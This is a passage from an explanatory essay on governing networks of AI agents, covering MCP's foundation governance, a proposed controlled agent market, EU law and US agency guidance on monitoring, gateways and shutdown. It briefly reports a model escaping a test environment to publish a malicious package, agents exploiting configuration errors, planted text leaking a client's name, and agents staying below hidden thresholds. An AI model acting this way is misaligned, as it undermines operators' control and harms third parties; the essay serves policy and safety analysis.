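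For the Lisbon trip, only the employee's company knows that the client's name is confidential and that the hotel has no use for it. A developer that hosts the model may receive the name without the reason for secrecy, and a government receives neither. The company is therefore best placed to decide. But others have to give it an incentive to protect strangers, for example through a government's fines or a cloud company's contract terms.

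Tool registries could check software before any agent uses it. The official MCP registry has so far done little of this. Bucknall and colleagues report that it relies on its community for moderation and has put off scanning source code and defending against malicious tool descriptions until later versions.

### The foundation behind the protocols

Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the nonprofit Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, in December 2025. The Agentic AI Foundation also took in OpenAI's AGENTS.md and Block's goose at launch, and added agentgateway, A2A and Agent Router between June and September 2026. One body now looks after the main formats that agents use and some of the software that could check their requests.

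Bucknall and colleagues examined who makes its decisions. Members pay according to their tier, and the charter limits the top tier, platinum, to eight members. The same eight companies have filled it since the launch: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each appoints one person to the governing board, which controls the budget and reviews new projects, and one to the technical committee. Gold members share a single board seat, and the two lower tiers have none. The eight companies therefore hold eight of the nine board seats and every seat on the technical committee.

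Similar funds share power more widely. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts the Kubernetes software for running programs in data centers, sets no limit on its top tier. Its gold and silver tiers get up to three board seats each, and contributors to its projects elect two more board members.

For a three-year startup period, the Agentic AI Foundation's charter also lets Anthropic, Block and OpenAI each veto charter changes, new policies, new projects and any increase in the limit of eight. They have this power because they are platinum members that contributed projects.

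MCP has its own hierarchy, led by two lead maintainers who hold "ultimate authority" over the protocol and are appointed for life unless they choose to leave. Below them, six core maintainers make the technical decisions. All of them work for the eight platinum companies, and some also hold posts in the foundation. One lead maintainer chairs the technical committee, and a core maintainer co-chairs it. Only the lead maintainers can propose changes to how MCP is governed, so they would have to propose any change that made them more accountable.

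The maintainers control a specification and its official development kits, but other developers can depart from both. This control does not let anyone at the foundation stop a hotel booking. The maintainers' influence comes from the number of people who build on their work.

### Fast decisions and accountable ones

Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that concentrated power may benefit security, or even be necessary for it. Two lead maintainers can adopt a protective feature without satisfying hundreds of participants, and the companies on the board can put it into widely used products. A small group can also keep the design coherent while the protocol grows quickly.

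The history of the internet partly supports this. In the 1980s, European authorities and manufacturers such as IBM backed Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a rival to the internet's TCP/IP protocols. National delegations negotiated complete OSI specifications before anyone had built working versions, and their compromises made the result too complex to implement easily. By the early 1990s, many of the OSI committees were coordinating their own work by email over TCP/IP. But the IETF, which maintained TCP/IP, was more open than its rival. It moved faster because it insisted on working software, so speed does not require a closed leadership.

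The argument against concentration is that the leaders' interests may differ from everyone else's. A maintainer who works for a model developer could favor that company's products, block a feature that would help a competitor, or refuse a security measure that would cost the employer money. Bucknall and colleagues object that the community would have no way to remove a maintainer who did this, and that the foundation's charter has no policy on conflicts of interest. They do not claim that any maintainer has acted this way.

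Developers who are unhappy with MCP can copy its code and start a competing protocol. The threat of this is weak because the companies that would have to support a competitor already support MCP through the foundation. The option also doesn't help people who depend on MCP but don't write code for it, such as hotel guests whose details pass through a booking tool.

Open procedures do not guarantee that power is spread evenly either. Bucknall and colleagues cite an analysis of the IETF's draft standards from 2010 to 2019, which found that the most influential tenth of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of the drafts. But IETF participants can remove their leaders, which MCP participants cannot do.

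MCP's record so far does not show whether concentrating authority helps. Its maintainers quickly replaced a weak registration method but did not change how local servers are launched. The rules at PyTorch, a project that builds tools for training AI models, are one possible compromise. PyTorch also gives its lead maintainer final authority, but a large enough majority of its core maintainers can remove that person. A similar rule would not slow MCP's everyday decisions, so the need for speed is a poor argument against it.

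### A market with conditions of entry

The foundation's rules cover the format of messages, not what large numbers of agents do together. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to govern those interactions. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear as a "patchwork" of narrower agents that pass work to one another.

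Their example is a financial report. One agent finds company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyzes them, and an orchestrator combines the results into a report that none of the agents could produce alone. A group of agents could acquire a dangerous ability in the same way, even if every agent had passed its own safety tests.

Their answer is to have agents trade services inside a controlled market with four layers of defense: the design of the market, safety standards for each agent, continuous monitoring, and outside law and insurance. Most of the controls in the first layer sit in infrastructure that all the agents share. If the hotel agent from the Lisbon example joined such a market, it would meet them in roughly this order:

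1. **Registration.** The agent gets a unique cryptographic identity in a central directory, tied to the verified legal identity of its owner. Without this it cannot enter.
2. **Role.** The agent registers as, say, a travel booker. The market then limits the tools and data it can use to those the role requires.
3. **Deposit.** Before the agent takes on high-risk work, it places money in escrow. It forfeits the money if an independent AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently.
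4. **Gateway.** The agent reaches the outside world only through approved gateways, and a person verifies outputs such as payments before they take effect.
5. **Ledger.** The market records transactions and decisions in a log that nobody can secretly alter.
6. **Circuit breaker.** If transactions between agents suddenly surge, or one group starts to monopolize computing power, the market raises its fees, limits the rate of requests or pauses all nonessential activity.

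Tomašev and colleagues present this as a research program and note that many of its parts are not yet developed. Among the difficulties they identify is that human verification may be too slow for a market that has to compete with unsupervised agents. NIST adds that, already in ordinary deployments, people who receive too many approval requests start to click "allow" without reading them.

The deposit depends on how often the market detects misconduct. Suppose an owner gains G from misconduct that goes undetected, and loses the deposit S, without any gain, if the market detects it. If the probability of detection is q, the owner expects to lose by cheating only when:

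q × S > (1 − q) × G

For a gain of 1,000 euros, the deposit has to exceed 4,000 euros if the detection rate is 20%, but only 250 euros if it is 80%. This calculation also assumes that the owner controls the agent. A deposit gives the owner a reason to choose and supervise the agent carefully, but an agent that pursues its task recklessly may disregard the owner's possible loss.

The layers are meant to protect each other, but this works only if their failures are largely unrelated. That is hard to achieve when so much depends on the shared directory. The market ties an agent's reputation, role and ownership to its identity, so an attacker who could alter the directory might defeat several controls at once, much as the intruder at Orange España caused other networks' filters to reject Orange's routes.

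The proposal's largest assumption is that agents' owners will take part. Tomašev and colleagues require a verified identity for entry, which works only if entry is worth having. They recognize that safety checks raise costs and that careless competitors may undercut careful ones. The following example uses invented prices for one booking to show how this could happen.

| Agent | Price | Chance of a 500-euro loss | Expected loss | Full cost |
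|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked | 1.20 euros | 1 in 10,000 | 0.05 euros | 1.25 euros |
| Unchecked | 1.00 euro | 1 in 1,000 | 0.50 euros | 1.50 euros |

Customers who know these figures and bear the loss will choose the checked agent, but others will choose the cheaper one, either because they cannot tell the two apart or because the losses fall on someone else. Tomašev and colleagues want reliable public reputations so that customers can tell agents apart. Losses that fall on others require rules on liability, which their proposal assigns to governments and insurers outside the market.

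### What the law requires and what agencies recommend

The European Union's AI Act is the most relevant binding law. It requires providers to assess high-risk systems, such as those used to select job applicants, before putting them on the market. These systems must also keep automatic logs and allow people to oversee them. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

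Kang, Yang and Amin (2025) observe in *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* that the Act's requirements mostly concern individual systems rather than the interacting systems in orchestration. Suppose a recruiter's agent asks one outside agent to summarize applications and another to check references. The recruiter's system may have complete logs, but these won't show how the outside agents reached their answers. Kang and colleagues propose a central control layer that would enforce rules and record every exchange between components, but no law requires anyone to build it.

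American agencies have been more specific about the routing layer, but only in voluntary guidance. The clearest example is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA published in October 2026. "Super intelligence" is the agencies' term for advanced AI. They wrote the guidance mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents, but say it may also apply to companies that deploy them.

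The agencies recommend that these organizations limit agents' network access to an approved list where possible and send any necessary traffic through a monitored gateway. Agents should communicate with one another only through intended channels, and operators should be able to block or shut them down quickly. The guidance also tells operators to expect agents to often find and exploit configuration errors, which is reasonable given that year's incidents. Operators should test their controls before relying on them. Later practices in the guidance cover keeping evidence and notifying the government.

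In their guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident narrowly, as a significant action that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed. If planted text causes an agent to send a client's name to a stranger, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it doesn't count as a control incident. A gateway could block the message whether or not it was instructed, but a company that followed only the reporting advice might not report it.

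NIST's other work is at an earlier stage. Under its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), which began in February, NIST has promised voluntary guidelines, support for open protocols and research into agent identity, but it leaves the standards to industry. In its identity project, the agency asks how agents could keep tamper-proof logs of their actions and how those logs could be linked to a person's authorization. Booth and colleagues plan to answer with a practice guide based on commercial products. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the project's series of posts in late October. Separately, in September, NIST (2026) completed guidelines on protecting the access tokens that a gateway would hold or check.

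A company can ignore any of these American documents without breaking the law. It may still have to follow the guidance if a government agency writes it into purchasing contracts or an insurer makes it a condition of coverage. Tomašev and colleagues favor a version of this in which licensed private auditors and insurers compete to check compliance with public safety goals. Bucknall and colleagues advise policymakers to accept that companies may set the working standard before any official body does. Purchasing rules are attractive in that case because a government can use them to require a security feature of an existing protocol without designing its own.

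### Agents outside the shared checkpoints

Many agents do not depend on any of the companies in the table's first three rows. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model, which is a trained model that its developer has released for download. The developer then does not see the prompts and cannot withdraw the model. Two agents that use such models can also exchange messages directly, without a router or gateway.

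This is a problem even for well-meaning companies. NIST notes that agents on employees' own machines often act through the employees' accounts and are hard to include in a central register. It expects local agents to persist because developers find them convenient, and recommends confining each one to a secure environment on the machine. That works for a company that manages its computers, but someone who wants to avoid controls can leave out the confinement.

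Different countries may also adopt different rules. The International Telecommunication Union and a Chinese government research institute have both begun work on agent standards. The aims of NIST's initiative include helping agents from different makers work together and "cementing U.S. dominance", and all eight of the Agentic AI Foundation's top members are American. Other governments have some reason to doubt that an identity register under American control would treat their companies fairly. Tomašev and colleagues call for international agreements to deny dangerous agents a safe haven, but these agents could still operate from any country that declined to join.

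These gaps matter because a check on the sender's side works only if every alternative applies it too. If nine model routers refuse a request and the tenth accepts it, the refusals do little more than delay it. Even Bitcanal, which eventually ran out of providers, found new ones twice.

### Checks at the services agents need

The strongest reply is to place checks where the agent's action takes effect. An agent on a private computer can plan a fraudulent payment without anyone's permission, but it still needs the victim's bank to transfer the money. The bank can check that the account holder authorized the payment, compare the amount with a limit, and hold a large payment to a new recipient until the customer confirms it. It can do this without knowing which model the agent uses or getting any router operator to cooperate.

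Public software repositories hold a similar position. If the repository that Claude Mythos 5 used had inspected new packages before releasing them, it might have stopped the malicious one, even though the test environment had failed to contain the model. The same inspection would apply to a package from a human attacker or from an open-weight model in another country.

Most services are not yet ready to recognize legitimate agents. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, existing bot-detection systems mainly block automation and do not confirm that a person has authorized an agent. A hotel that blocks all automated visitors will turn away legitimate agents along with fraudulent ones, but admitting them all would leave it with no check. The coalitions want standards that tie an agent to the person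 who authorized it and limit it to what that person has allowed.

Shared passwords make this harder. NIST observes that businesses have little or no control over the identities of agents that consumers bring to them. Work on credentials that belong to an agent but are linked to its user is still at an early stage. NIST expects consumers to keep sharing passwords until the secure method is also easy.

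A check at the service also has limits that better credentials would not remove. The bank sees one payment but not the plan behind it. It can protect its own accounts, but an agent willing to attack any poorly defended company can look for one without such checks. Some harmful uses need no outside service, such as when a local model explains to its user how to make something dangerous.

### When the checkpoint serves someone else

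A checkpoint that can block harmful requests can also block politically inconvenient ones. In 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube using the same routers that carried ordinary traffic. An agent gateway would allow more precise censorship. A government could order the gateway's operator to reject requests about a banned newspaper or remove certain facts from answers, and users might never learn that anything was missing.

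Competitors are also at risk. A cloud company that sells its own models could route requests away from a rival's models and call this a safety measure. A registry could delay a competitor's listing and cite security as the reason. Outsiders would struggle to prove that either action was anticompetitive, because a real safety rule can also put one company at a disadvantage.

A checkpoint that reads more data can reveal more about the people who use it. A complete record of the Lisbon trip would show where the employee slept, whom the company was meeting and perhaps why. European data-protection law limits how much personal information a company can collect and how long it can keep it, so a European firm can't log everything in case it proves useful. Some checks need little information. For example, a bank can verify a signed spending limit without reading the agent's conversation.

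Tomašev and colleagues recognize that powerful people, or the AI system itself, could capture the central parts of their market and use the safety controls against others. They call for ways to keep those in charge accountable but do not specify them. They also recommend hiding the exact conditions that trigger an intervention, since an agent that knew the threshold could stay just below it. This makes accountability harder, because a company cannot contest a rule it has never seen, and those in charge could use a hidden rule against sudden surges as an excuse to slow down a fast-growing rival.

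Financial audits, which Tomašev and colleagues use as a comparison, suggest a partial solution. A company knows the accounting rules in advance but not which transactions the auditor will examine. A checkpoint could likewise publish the kinds of conduct it forbids and keep only its detection thresholds secret, though an outside auditor could inspect them. Anyone it refused should be told which rule it applied and, unlike Bitcanal, have someone independent to appeal to.
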